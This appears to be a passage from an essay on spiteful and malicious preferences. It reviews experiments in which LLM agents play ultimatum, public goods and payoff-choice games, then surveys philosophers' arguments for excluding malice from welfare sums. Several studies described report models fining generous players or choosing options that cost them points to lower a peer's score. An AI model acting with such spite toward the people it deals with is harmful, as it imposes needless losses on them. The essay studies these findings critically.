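Language models can reproduce people's willingness to lose money in order to retaliate when researchers ask them to act as people. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which a player who rejects a proposed division of money leaves both players with nothing. When acting as named people, the largest model almost always accepted offers of half or more of the money and rarely accepted offers of a tenth or less, much as people do. Smaller models accepted equally often whatever the offer.

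When asked for advice, GPT-3.5 recommended retaliation much less often than people choose it. In *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, the model suggested rejecting unfair offers at most 10% of the time, whereas people rejected up to 40%. It almost never suggested rejection if nobody had proposed the unequal split, so its advice depended on whether a person had acted unfairly. The comparison between prediction and advice is loose because the models and tasks differed, but a model can predict that a person would retaliate without advising anyone to do it.

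In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), agents built on GPT-4o watched a player keep all of his $10 instead of sharing it. Each agent could then pay $2 to take $6 from him. Every agent did so until the researchers gave them individual backgrounds and personalities, after which some did not. Fewer punished when nobody would find out, but a substantial number still did. Cross and colleagues see this as a sign that people punish partly for moral reasons. It is weaker evidence about the model's own aims, because GPT-4o may have learned that characters like these punish selfishness even in private. The fact that every agent punished before being given a personality suggests a strong default toward punishment, but the target was a selfish player, not a cooperator.

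### Fining the generous

The closest parallel to the sixteen-city experiment is in a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). Teo had models from the Qwen 2.5 family play the same game with the same payoffs and fines. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

The table shows how much more punishment a player received for each extra token contributed.

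| Model size (billions of parameters) | All rounds | First round only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| 1.5 | +0.62 | +1.41 |
| 3 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 7 | +0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | +0.41 | +1.04 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

In three of the six model sizes, generous players clearly received more fines, while the largest model mostly fined low contributors. Teo likens the first pattern to antisocial punishment in people, but the resemblance is limited because Andrews found no such pattern in any of the sixteen cities.

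The models do not seem to have been taking revenge either. The correlation between the fines a model received in one round and the fines it imposed in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12 at every size. Teo concludes that the models that punish generosity do so by reflex, starting in the first round. The figures support this for the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but the 7-billion-parameter model fined low contributors in the first round and only started fining generous ones later.

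The apparent punishment of generosity could also come from a tendency to write larger numbers next to larger numbers. The prompt listed what each member had given and asked for a number from 0 to 10 beside each name, so a small model with this tendency would give the most generous members the largest fines without representing harm at all. Teo did not test this, but the results shifted substantially when the prompt called the fines "fees", "points" or "punishment" instead of "deductions", although the payoffs stayed the same. If the fines reflected a preference for others to lose tokens, changing what they were called should have had little effect.

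Teo's draft has a single author, covers one older family of models, and presents these results in an appendix as a secondary observation that needs replication. The program recorded a fine of zero whenever it could not read a model's answer. Teo thinks this made little difference to the pattern, but if the program failed to read 30% of answers at random, the figures in the table would be about 30% too close to zero. If it failed more often for some contributions than for others, the figures could be wrong in either direction.

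### Rewards, messages and rivals

Other models reward more often than they fine. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play fifteen rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy could join a group that allowed fines and rewards or one that allowed neither. People in a similar experiment imposed 1.66 punishments for every reward, but the figure was between 0 and 0.88 for the nine models and settings tested.

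A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the recipient only 1, so kindness alone would justify it only for someone who cared more about the recipient than about themselves. The models were more likely encouraging contributions or being agreeable out of habit. In either case, they had not simply picked up the human taste for punishment.

Several models trained to reason at length before answering were less cooperative. One of them, o1-mini, contributed 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time. Its stated reason was that giving nothing would maximise its payoff. Contributing so little is selfish but not spiteful, since a player with a spite weight of zero would do the same. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report how often models punished but not whether they punished cooperators, so we can't tell from their results how common antisocial punishment was.

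*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) contains a hint that AI systems pick up spite from people. Four different models played a public goods game with fines, and in one version each could first send the others a single word. The messages raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Exploitation only moves tokens between players, and higher contributions make the group richer, so the cost of fines must have grown by more than the extra contributions were worth. The averages do not show how many of those fines fell on cooperators.

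The same study also shows how a lesson can be applied too widely. Some agents first played short games that rewarded defecting, and another model wrote up the lessons for them. In the longer game with fines, these agents earned 154 tokens on average, compared with 251 for agents who had played the same short games but received bland advice. Many expected betrayal and defected before anyone had betrayed them. They were pessimistic rather than malicious. The lessons were in their instructions, so the models had not changed.

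*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025), a study of envy-like choices in eight models, found what looks more like ill will. Each model chose among four pairs of payoffs for itself and a peer. It could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead, and again after seeing what the peer had supposedly chosen. Llama-4-Maverick moved towards options that lowered its own score as well as the peer's. In one set of payoffs, the harshest option took 1 point from the model and 6 from the peer, while a milder one gave the model 2 and took 2 from the peer. The harshest option is the best of the four only for a player with a spite weight above 3/4.

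Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Mistral-Small as consistently cooperative, but the payoffs cast doubt on that label. In the first table, it reliably chose 4 points for itself and 2 for the peer over 5 for itself and 7 for the peer. It gave up 1 point and left the peer 5 worse off, which is worthwhile to anyone with a spite weight above 0.2 or a dislike of being behind. Claude-3.7-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 made the same choice, but the researchers call it competitive in those models. They also meant the table to keep the gap between the players constant, but the model trails by 2 points under one option and leads by 2 under the other three.

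After an aggressive move by its peer, Qwen-3-30B switched from the option worth 5 points to one worth 1. This is hard to explain even as rivalry, because an option worth 4 would have given it the same lead. Compared with that option, it gave up 3 points just to take 3 more from the peer. A person who did this would seem vengeful, but the model may have miscalculated. The instructions presented the task as a competitive evaluation, and a model that had learned to win contests would have reason to attack a rival without wishing it ill.

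The study's questionnaires are even weaker evidence. Gemini-2.0-Flash, for example, wrote that it was infuriating to be surpassed by a lesser model. But it had been asked to reflect on how hard it is to bear another model's superior intelligence, and Ramamoorthy and colleagues accept that models may describe emotions they do not have.

### What would count as a lasting goal

If a model had a lasting goal of harming others, we would expect it to do more harm when it has to give up less to do so, whatever the fines are called and whichever character it is playing. We would also expect this in ordinary tasks where nobody has mentioned a contest. None of these studies tested one model in all these ways. A few odd choices in a game could come from a spiteful goal, but we would also expect them from a model that was trained on a lot of text about rivalry and sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes.

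Even a model that behaved spitefully throughout its early training might not stay that way. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities. Early habits may become the system's final goals, in which case the order of training matters a great deal. Or the final goals may depend only on what training rewards and which solutions the system learns most easily. The researchers do not know which is closer to the truth, or whether developers could predict the final goals in either case.

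All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Teo describes a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models played 38 games and the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about how another will behave.

### When people know they are teaching a machine

Imitation also depends on how people choose to act when they train an AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which participants accepted or rejected offers in the ultimatum game. According to WashU, the researchers' university, each experiment had about 200 to 300 participants and stakes of $1 to $6. Participants who knew that their choices would train an AI to make offers rejected more unfair ones, even though this cost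 them money. They continued to insist on fairness after they learned that their choices were no longer training an AI.

A value learner that attributed these rejections to spite alone would overestimate ill will. Suppose somebody offers Mary $1 out of $6. Rejecting the offer costs her $1 and the proposer $5, so spite alone would make her reject it only if her spite weight towards him were above 0.2. If it is 0.1, she values his loss at 50 cents and accepts. Now suppose she knows that her choice will train an AI, and the prospect of fairer offers is worth 60 cents to her. Rejecting is then worth $1.10 to her, so she rejects the offer. A machine that ignored the 60 cents would estimate her spite weight to be at least 0.2, twice its true value.

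It is less clear what the 60 cents stands for. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) raises two possibilities, an intuitive response to social norms and a deliberate attempt to earn more. If Mary expects to face the AI herself, she is giving up money now to get better offers later. If she expects other people to face it, she may be giving up money for their sake, and the machine would misclassify her kindness as spite. If she still rejects offers once the training is over, she can't be doing so to get better ones, but she might be acting out of a habit she formed during training.

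Knowing that a machine is learning from them might also lead people to hide malice they would otherwise act on. In Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment, students destroyed far more money when their partners could not tell who had done it. A learner could compare people who know about the training with people who do not, although recording people without telling them raises other problems. The learner should not simply throw away choices people make to teach it, because these may show how they want machines to treat everyone. Mary's rejection is good evidence that she wants an AI to make fair offers, but poor evidence that she wants the proposer to lose $5.

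## What follows if malicious preferences are counted like any others?

If a planner counts malicious preferences like any others, cruelty raises total welfare whenever enough people want it, and two people who hate each other enough will both vote for an outcome that ruins them both. Most people would reject both results. But the case for adding up preferences is strong, and some philosophers and economists who accept it see no good reason to make an exception for malice.

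### Why add up preferences?

One reason to count people's preferences is the Golden Rule. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) writes that he ultimately wants his own preferences satisfied, which is not always the same as being made happier, and that satisfying other people's preferences is therefore the nicest way to treat them. The Golden Rule doesn't settle what a planner should do when preferences conflict. Harsanyi, the economist from whom Russell takes the principle of preference autonomy, argued in 1955 for adding preferences up.

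His aggregation theorem is about prospects, meaning sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Two of its assumptions are that each person ranks prospects by expected utility (the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up) and that the planner does so too. The other is the Pareto principle. If everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, so must the planner, and if somebody also prefers it, the planner must prefer it. It follows that the planner ranks prospects by a weighted sum,

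W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

where each U is one person's utility and each weight a is positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the sum comes from with an example about fruit. In a simplified version of their proof, Ann wants an apple and Bob wants a strawberry. One coin toss gives either both of them their fruit or neither of them. Another gives either Ann her apple or Bob his strawberry, but never both. Each person has a 50% chance of fruit either way, so neither minds which coin the planner tosses, and by the Pareto principle the planner should not mind either. If the outcome with no fruit has value 0, then half the value of "both" must equal half the value of "Ann only" plus half the value of "Bob only", so the value of "both" is the sum of the other two.

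The fruit example is easiest to follow if Ann does not care what Bob gets, but the theorem also holds if she does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the theorem assumes nothing about what well-being consists of. If U represents everything a person prefers, it includes his spite, and the Pareto principle requires the planner to respect that spite. Harsanyi wanted to exclude antisocial preferences, but he needed a separate argument to do so.

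The theorem has other limits. Mongin and Pivato note in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that the weights need not be equal. They also discuss the economist Amartya Sen's objection that these utilities describe how people choose between risks and may not measure how strongly they want things or how well their lives go. If people disagree about probabilities as well as about what they want, a planner generally cannot satisfy all the assumptions at once. These are serious problems for anyone who wants to add up welfare, but they apply to harmless preferences as much as to malicious ones.

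### One victim and a crowd

Suppose a crowd wants to see a man flogged. He would lose 10 units of utility and each spectator would gain 0.1. With more than 100 spectators, the flogging would increase total utility. In a stadium of 50,000, the increase would be 4,990 units.

If there are enough spectators, each needs only slight spite for the harm to raise the sum. A spectator who gains 0.1 from the man's loss of 10 has a spite weight of 0.01. He would give up at most a penny to make the man lose a pound, and would look harmless in the public goods game. If n spectators all have the same spite weight σ, the harm raises the sum whenever nσ is greater than 1, whatever the size of the harm, provided that their satisfaction grows in proportion to it.

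Goodwill counts too, and it can protect the victim. Suppose 100 of 1,000 onlookers have a spite weight of 0.02 and the other 900 care about him slightly, with a weight of −0.01. The malicious onlookers gain 20 in total, the kind ones lose 90 and the man loses 10, so the flogging lowers the sum by 80. But this protection is weakest for those who need it most. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) cites a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds it very disagreeable even to know that a small minority is present. If the minority is small enough and the prejudice strong enough, removing the minority raises the sum.

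Giving the victim more weight only raises the number of spectators needed to justify the flogging. If the planner counts the victim's utility ten times as heavily as theirs, the flogging increases the sum once there are more than 1,000 spectators. Discounting the spectators' pleasure by nine-tenths has the same effect. Chang therefore argues that a planner must exclude such satisfactions entirely, because if they were only discounted, a large enough ratio of persecutors to victims would still justify genocide.

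Sen made a related objection with a society of two people. In one version, the government taxes the richer person to help the poorer one. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. Sen chose the numbers so that each person has the same utility in both versions. A welfarist theory, which judges outcomes by people's utilities alone, must rank the two as equally good.

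### Two people who want each other's loss

Suppose two brothers each have a spite weight of 1.5 towards the other. If both lose 1, each brother's utility changes by −1 + 1.5 × 1 = 0.5. Both prefer this to losing nothing, and the sum of their utilities rises by 1. If both lose 10, each brother's utility rises by 5, so they would agree to that even more readily. A machine that counted their actual preferences would therefore recommend harming both brothers, and both would consent.

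Laundering sets both spite weights to zero. The mutual loss then lowers the sum by 2, so the planner leaves the brothers alone, which neither of them wants. In the flogging case, laundering at least produces the outcome the victim prefers, but here it goes against everyone's preferences. This violates even the weakest form of the Pareto principle, which says that an outcome is better if every person prefers it.

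Spite weights above 1 are extreme, but some people in the experiment by Weber, Weisel and Gächter acted as if they had such a weight. In larger groups, much milder ill will is enough to make a loss for everyone count as a gain. If each of n people has a spite weight of σ towards each of the others and everyone loses 1, each person's utility changes by (n − 1)σ − 1. With 21 people and a weight of 0.1, each person's utility rises by 1. This assumes that ill will towards many people adds up, which is doubtful.

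The law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell think that overruling unanimity is a decisive objection. In *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle* (1999), they argue that giving weight to any idea of fairness, except one solely about the distribution of income, will sometimes mean choosing a rule that makes everyone worse off. The proof, which they restate in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (2000), is short if everyone is in the same position, as the brothers are. Suppose fairness favours one rule and total well-being is higher under a second. Everyone has an equal share of the total, so everyone is better off under the second rule.

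Chang tries to keep both principles by giving unanimity priority, so that fairness, including the exclusion of malice, applies only when people disagree. This protects the man in front of the crowd but lets the brothers ruin each other. Kaplow and Shavell reply that under this rule the tiniest unanimous gain outweighs any amount of unfairness. For example, if the brothers' spite weights were 1.001, each would gain 0.001 from the mutual loss and the planner would have to approve it, whereas the planner would forbid it if the weights were 0.999.

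A simple version of the rule can also rank options in a circle. This happens if there is a third option, in which one brother loses 2 and the other gains 1. Without spite, the totals are 0 if the planner leaves the brothers alone, −1 for the lopsided option and −2 for the mutual loss. Leaving them alone therefore beats the lopsided option, which beats the mutual loss. The brothers disagree about both comparisons, so the unanimity condition doesn't change either result. But both prefer the mutual loss to being left alone, so the option with the lowest total beats the one with the highest. Chang avoids such circles in his own proposals by giving up other conditions that theorists often impose on a ranking.

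A more basic reply is to question whether laundering makes the brothers worse off at all. It does if being well off means getting what one wants. But the mutual loss leaves each brother with less, and if he never hears about the other's loss, nothing in his own life has gone better. Unanimity is usually a good guide because people usually want what is good for them, but overruling the brothers leaves each of them richer. A defender of Kaplow and Shavell can answer that the brothers are the best judges of what matters to them. Anyone who launders their preferences therefore needs an account of what is good for a person that goes beyond getting what he wants. The planner could also let the brothers harm each other if they insist, without counting this as a benefit and arranging it for them.

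### The sadist's pleasure

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart defended the view that even a sadist's pleasure is good in itself. In his half of *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), he imagines a universe with only one conscious being, who is delighted by the false belief that others exist and are in agony. Smart thinks this universe is better than an empty one, and better than one whose only inhabitant grieves over the same imaginary agony, because the sadist is happy and has nobody to hurt.

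Smart admits that the case is repugnant, but he attributes our reaction to conditioning. If we had been given an electric shock every time we tasted cheese as children, we would find cheese disgusting. Likewise, he says, sadists in our world always do harm, so we have learned to dislike sadism itself and not just its results. This may well be how the feeling arises, but it does not show that the feeling is mistaken. Upbringing also helps to explain our pity for victims, which Smart would not want us to discount.

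His example also supports less than it seems to. The deluded sadist enjoys himself, but his preference is unsatisfied, because he wants other people to suffer and nobody is suffering. A planner who counted only pleasure could please a real sadist with a convincing film, but satisfying his preference would require someone to actually suffer.

People who share Smart's view that only well-being matters can still disagree about malicious pleasure, and Bramble's *Welfarism* describes two options. Irwin Goldstein holds that the pleasure is good for the person who feels it, and that we confuse its value to him with the badness of his character. Fred Feldman suggests that a pleasure may be worth less to a person if its object is ugly or false. If cruelty is such an object, the spectators gain less than they think. But unless each spectator's gain falls to zero, a larger crowd can make up for the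 reduction.

### Hare and the fantastic cases

R. M. Hare, another utilitarian philosopher, thought examples like these were a trick. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. In daily life we follow simple principles we learned growing up. At the critical level, according to a London Review of Books review of his *Moral Thinking*, we work out what justifies those principles and may not rely on moral intuitions. Hare did not expect the everyday principles to give reliable answers in far-fetched situations, since they are meant for ordinary ones. He accepted that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to be satisfied if it were intense enough to outweigh all the resulting suffering, but he said that obviously no real Nazi had a desire that strong.

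Chang replies that the example does not need intense desires. It can include more Nazis, each with a desire of ordinary strength, just as the crowd needs a spite weight of only 0.01 if it is large enough. Hare thought the necessary ratio of Nazis to victims would also be close to fantasy. That is much less obvious when there are very few victims, and it is not far-fetched for a single victim to face a nation of millions.

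Hare's distinction also leaves the main question open. He may be right that intuitions can mislead us in strange cases, but he has not shown that they do so here. A person who knows all the facts can think about the flogging at length and still conclude that the crowd's enjoyment is no reason for it.

The problem also arises in ordinary policy. Chang asks whether racist or xenophobic preferences should count in favour of segregation or immigration restrictions. If the other costs and benefits of such a policy are nearly equal, satisfying even a little prejudice could decide the outcome. One of his examples is *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), in which the United States Supreme Court ruled that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had married a man of another race. The Court accepted that private prejudice might be beyond the law's reach, but held that the law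 could not give effect to it.

### Are side effects enough?

Smart thought that in all actual cases sadism does enough harm to condemn it, whatever we think of the pleasure itself. Chang reports similar arguments from Hare and from Kaplow and Shavell, who expect the losses to others to exceed the sadist's gain. They add that refusing to satisfy such preferences may lead people to give them up.

Fear is the most obvious side effect. A flogging in front of 1,000 spectators raises the sum by 90. If each spectator also loses 0.2 through fear of being next, the sum falls by 110. Fear counts against the flogging in this way when anybody could be next, but much less so if the victims always come from a minority that the spectators could never belong to. Suppose the minority has 20 members, and the 19 who escape the flogging each lose 5 through fear. The minority's total loss is then 105, so the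 flogging still raises the sum if there are more than 1,050 spectators, compared with 100 if nobody is afraid.

The risk that the flogging will encourage more cruelty is an even weaker safeguard. A planner who counts malicious preferences must also count them when judging the later cruelties. If each of these draws a large enough crowd, each raises the sum, so encouraging them is a benefit. The risk counts against the flogging only if the later cruelty has few people to enjoy it, as when a spectator goes home and beats his child.

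Chang points out that we would still oppose genocide if we were convinced that the majority's hatred could never change, so the hope that people will give up their hatred doesn't explain our opposition either.

Satisfying malicious preferences sometimes has no side effects. Suppose an old man lives alone, far from the village where he grew up. Two hundred villagers still want him to suffer, each with a preference worth 0.1, but none of them will ever hear of him again. A computer program that administers pensions could stop his heating allowance, a loss to him of 10, and he would take it for a clerical error. Nobody would be frightened or learn to be cruel. The villagers would get what they want without knowing it, which would add 20, so the sum would rise by 10. A planner who counted preferences would therefore have a reason to stop the allowance, but one who counted only pleasure would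 not, because the villagers would feel nothing.

A defender of counting every preference could reply that people would eventually discover how the program worked and come to fear it. Perhaps they would, but this reply makes the risk of discovery the only thing wrong with stopping the old man's heating allowance.

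## On what principle could malicious preferences be left out?

The best reason to leave malicious preferences out of a welfare sum is that, if they count, a person's own happiness counts for less the more people hate him. But the same reasoning also excludes kind preferences about others, and it does not exclude any pleasure a sadist actually feels. Other arguments avoid one or both of these results, but each relies on an assumption that someone who wants to count every preference can reject.

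### Goodwill as the basis of the sum

Harsanyi wanted a planner to count only people's true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for choosing. He distinguished these from manifest preferences, which show in a person's behaviour and may come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. In 1977 he added that some people's true preferences may still be sadistic, envious, resentful or malicious, and that the planner should exclude these altogether.

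Harsanyi argues that we should care about satisfying other people's preferences out of goodwill and human sympathy. If Ann has goodwill towards Tom, she has a reason to help him get what he wants, but no amount of goodwill can oblige her to help him hurt Bill out of sheer malice. The duty to satisfy preferences therefore does not extend to malicious ones. Tom remains a member of the moral community, and the planner still counts his wishes for food, company and work, but the hostile part of his personality has no claim to be counted.

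If Ann owes nothing to any one sadist's malice, the number of sadists makes no difference. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (1995) quotes Harsanyi as saying that sympathy can hardly require us to help sadists cause unnecessary suffering, even if a very large number of them would gain a great deal. Goodin compares this with John Stuart Mill's case against letting people sell themselves into slavery. If we respect people's choices because we value their freedom, we have no reason to respect a choice to give it up.

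Utilitarian planners regularly hurt one person for another's sake, so Harsanyi can't mean that goodwill never allows this. A new railway may spoil Bill's view and still be worth building for the passengers. But the lost view is only a by-product of what the passengers want, whereas Tom wants Bill to be worse off.

The sum was meant to tell us which acts are wrong, but Harsanyi seems to settle part of that question before he adds anything up. Neither of his arguments for the sum leads to excluding malicious preferences. The aggregation theorem works for any preferences, including spiteful ones. His other argument, which Ng (1999) restates and defends in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, is about which society a person would choose if he had an equal chance of being anyone in it, with that individual's circumstances and tastes. A rational chooser would maximise his expected utility,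 which equals the average utility of everyone in the society. If he had an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 spectators at the flogging or the man they flog, his expected gain from allowing it would be about 0.09, so he would allow it even though he was choosing impartially.

Harsanyi has a fair reply, because he never claimed to derive morality from reason alone. He thought rational argument could show only what follows if a person already wants to act in ways an impartially sympathetic observer would approve of. Sympathy is therefore one of his premises, and a person who rejects it has no obvious reason to care about the sum of people's utilities either.

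This still leaves open what sympathy requires. Smart, who thought a deluded sadist's pleasure was good in itself, could say that a sympathetic observer will be sorry when any sadist misses out on pleasure. Harsanyi needs sympathy to mean wishing people well without adopting all their aims, as a mother can love her son without helping him bully his sister. Most people understand sympathy this way, but it involves a moral judgement about which aims to adopt, and Harsanyi knew that he had no general rule for making that judgement. He mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we need to respect only legitimate interests, and regrets that Nelson gave no clear test of which interests are legitimate.

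Even so, the argument gives designers a basis other than their own taste for deciding which preferences to leave out. It does not justify removing a preference for religious devotion, for example, because a devout person can usually have what he wants without anyone being worse off.

### Preferences about what other people should get

According to a summary by BLTC Research, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. He held that a government that owes all its citizens equal concern and respect should count only the personal ones. This test would count each person's wish to be rich and exclude my wish that you should be poor, without anyone having to judge whether a preference is nasty.

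Dworkin's reason was that external preferences let some people count more than once. In one of his examples, a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. 40 people want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and another 20 would use neither but favour the pool because they admire athletes. If all these preferences are equally strong and the planner counts every one, the pool wins by 60 to 50, but if he counts only what people want for themselves, the theatre wins by 50 to 40. The 20 admirers change the result in the swimmers' favour, and people who despise a group can change a result against it in the same way.

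H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, rejected this in his essay *Between Utility and Rights* (1979, reprinted in Nino's collection *Rights*, 1992). In Hart's view, a planner who counts the 20 admirers is counting 20 more people once, not counting the swimmers twice. If he ignores the admirers, he undercounts them and so fails to treat them as equals. Hart's example was the 1967 law that decriminalised sex between men in England. It may have passed only because heterosexual people with nothing to gain supported it, but its defeated opponents could hardly complain that counting those supporters had denied them equal concern.

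Hart also doubted that a minority is insulted when it loses to other people's external preferences, since it may have lost simply because it was smaller. He thought that when a majority takes away a minority's freedom, the wrong is the loss of freedom, not any inequality in how preferences are counted.

A defender of Dworkin can answer the charge of undercounting by pointing out that a welfare sum measures how well people's lives go, and a pool that the admirers never visit may do nothing for their lives. Ignoring their judgement about what the town should do would be unfair in a vote, but a welfare sum does not count such judgements. This answer is good if a planner is adding up well-being, but weaker if he is adding up everything people want, as Harsanyi's theorem allows.

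Dworkin later argued that a planner who counts some external preferences contradicts himself. The planner adds up everyone's preferences on the ground that nobody's matter more or less because of who he is. If he counts a Nazi's wish that Jews matter less, he lets a denial of equality influence a procedure he adopted for the sake of equality. One possible reply is that the planner doesn't contradict himself, because he never accepts the Nazi's theory. He treats the wish as a fact about what one person would like, and grants it only if the sum favours it. This reply seems logically right, but Jews would still end up with less because other people wanted them to, which was what Dworkin objected to.

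Dworkin's test is also hard to apply, because people can express malice as a preference about their own lives. A man who wants to live on a street without any members of a minority is, at least in form, asking for something for himself. Dworkin recognised that personal preferences often depend on external ones in this way, so a planner who uses his test has to find out why people want what they want.

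### What people would filter out for themselves

Goodin looks within people's own preferences for grounds to leave out the malicious ones. In a chapter of his book *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, he accepts that there is something embarrassing about a theory that cannot distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from that of indulging his sadism. The usual remedy is to give everybody rights that no sum of benefits can override. Goodin thinks philosophers turned to rights too quickly, before asking whether they could clean up the preferences themselves.

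He distinguishes output filters from input filters. An output filter rules out certain decisions however many people want them, which is mostly how rights work. An input filter removes certain preferences before the planner adds anything up. In theory, Dworkin objected to external preferences as inputs, but in practice he relied on rights, which forbid decisions that those preferences would probably have produced. He thought it was futile to tell legislators to ignore external preferences, because voters would replace any legislator who ignored them.

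Input and output filters can lead to different decisions. Suppose a town must put a rubbish dump either next to a minority district, where the residents would lose 10 units of welfare, or on the other side of town, where the residents would lose 6. A hundred people dislike the minority and would each gain 0.05 units from seeing the dump put near the minority. If their malice is counted, the first site has a net loss of 5 and is chosen. An output filter based on a right not to be flogged or expelled doesn't change this, because neither site violates that right. An input filter removes the 5 units of malicious gain, so the dump goes on the other side of town.

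Goodin's main objection to relying on rights is that weighing people's contempt for their neighbours as a reason degrades those neighbours, even if rights then protect them. For example, a family might learn that the council considered their neighbours' wish to drive them out, found it strong enough to act on, and gave up the plan only because a court would have stopped it. The family would be safe, but the council would still have insulted them. Goodin also doubts that rights can be justified by a private sphere in which a person's acts affect nobody else, since nearly every act affects somebody else.

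But an input filter does not guarantee a decent outcome. If a crowd wanted the victim's house instead of his pain, the filter would find no malice to remove, and the crowd's combined preferences could still outweigh his. Goodin accepts that rights are useful as a second line of defence.

He gives five grounds for filtering inputs. One is that people's choices may not reflect what they want, as when someone acts on a false belief. Another is a bargain in which each person gives up his wish to interfere with others if they do the same. Suppose two neighbours each gain 1 from meddling in the other's life and lose 3 when the other meddles in theirs. If both meddle, each has a net loss of 2, so both would agree that nobody should count such wishes.

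The third ground is that people have preferences about their own preferences. If a man hates his brother but wishes he didn't, a planner who ignores the hatred is following the man's own wishes. Goodin concedes that comparing the strength of the two preferences isn't enough, because the hatred may be much stronger than the wish to be free of it. The planner has to give the wish extra weight, for instance because it expresses the kind of person the man wants to be.

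The fourth and most ingenious ground is that some preferences imply others that a person does not acknowledge. Goodin borrows from Jon Elster's account of a paradox in Hegel. A master who treats his slave like cattle can get no satisfaction from the slave's recognition, just as a country gains no prestige from being recognised by its own colony. Likewise, a sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog only because people regard a man as having greater dignity. If public policy reduced his victims to the level of dogs, he would have nothing left to enjoy. Goodin concludes that the sadist's own preferences imply that policy should respect his victims' dignity, even if he denies it.

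This argument works only for sadists who want to humiliate their victims. A sadist who wants to cause pain but not humiliation does not need his victim to have any special standing. Even a sadist who wants to humiliate needs society to respect people's dignity only in general, and would welcome an exception for his next victim.

Goodin's last ground for leaving out malicious preferences is Harsanyi's appeal to sympathy, which is based on the planner's reason for adding up preferences, not on anything the malicious person wants.

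Goodin also thinks that people filter their own preferences when they decide things together. He cites village meetings in Thailand, where people often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because the community's interests became more important to them during the discussion. American voters seem to respond more to the national economy than to changes in their own finances. He suggests that because a single vote almost never decides an election, people use it to take a moral stand. But this kind of filtering mainly removes selfishness. Goodin admits that "principled malevolence" would get through, because someone who believes that a group deserves to suffer regards that belief as a moral stand.

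The bargain has a similar gap, because a majority of a thousand has little to fear from a minority of ten. Its members would give up something they enjoy and get almost nothing in return. Goodin accepts that only moral principle can explain why people tolerate rules protecting such a minority. None of his first four grounds justifies filtering out the preferences of someone who hates wholeheartedly, understands the facts and belongs to a secure majority. He replies that he never promised a complete filter and meant only to show that people's own preferences justify more filtering than critics suppose. He allows that a planner may eventually have to appeal to ideals that not everyone shares.

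### Counting each person's welfare once

Ng offers a reason for leaving out malicious preferences that would apply even to someone who hates wholeheartedly. A planner who adds up everyone's happiness and also counts what people want for one another counts some of that happiness twice.

In his example, with names added, Adam cares only about his own happiness, while Beth also cares about Adam's, half as much as her own. A planner has to choose between two outcomes, labelled x and y in the table.

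| Outcome | Adam's happiness | Beth's happiness | Total happiness | Beth's utility (her happiness plus half of Adam's) | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 11 |

Total happiness is higher in x, but total utility is higher in y, because Adam's happiness counts fully in his own utility and at half weight in Beth's. A planner who maximizes total utility therefore takes 5 units of happiness from Beth to give Adam 4. The planner does this only because Beth cares about Adam, yet she would not choose it herself, since her own utility falls from 8 to 5.

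Counting what people want for others penalises kind people but rewards spiteful ones. Suppose Beth had a spite weight of 0.5 towards Adam, and the planner could take 1.5 units of happiness from him to give her 1. Total happiness would fall by 0.5. But Beth would value Adam's loss at 0.75, so total utility would rise by 0.25, and a planner maximising total utility would make the transfer.

The same arithmetic explains why a crowd can outweigh its victim. If n people each have a spite weight of σ towards a man, his happiness counts once in his own utility and −σ times in each of theirs, so its total weight is 1 − nσ. Even 50 enemies with a weight of 0.01 make his happiness count half as much as it should. Friends have the opposite effect. If ten friends each give his happiness a weight of 0.1, it counts twice. It is hard to see why a planner should care more about people who have more friends.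 I think this version of Dworkin's complaint is stronger than his own, because it applies to anyone who tries to measure how well people's lives go.

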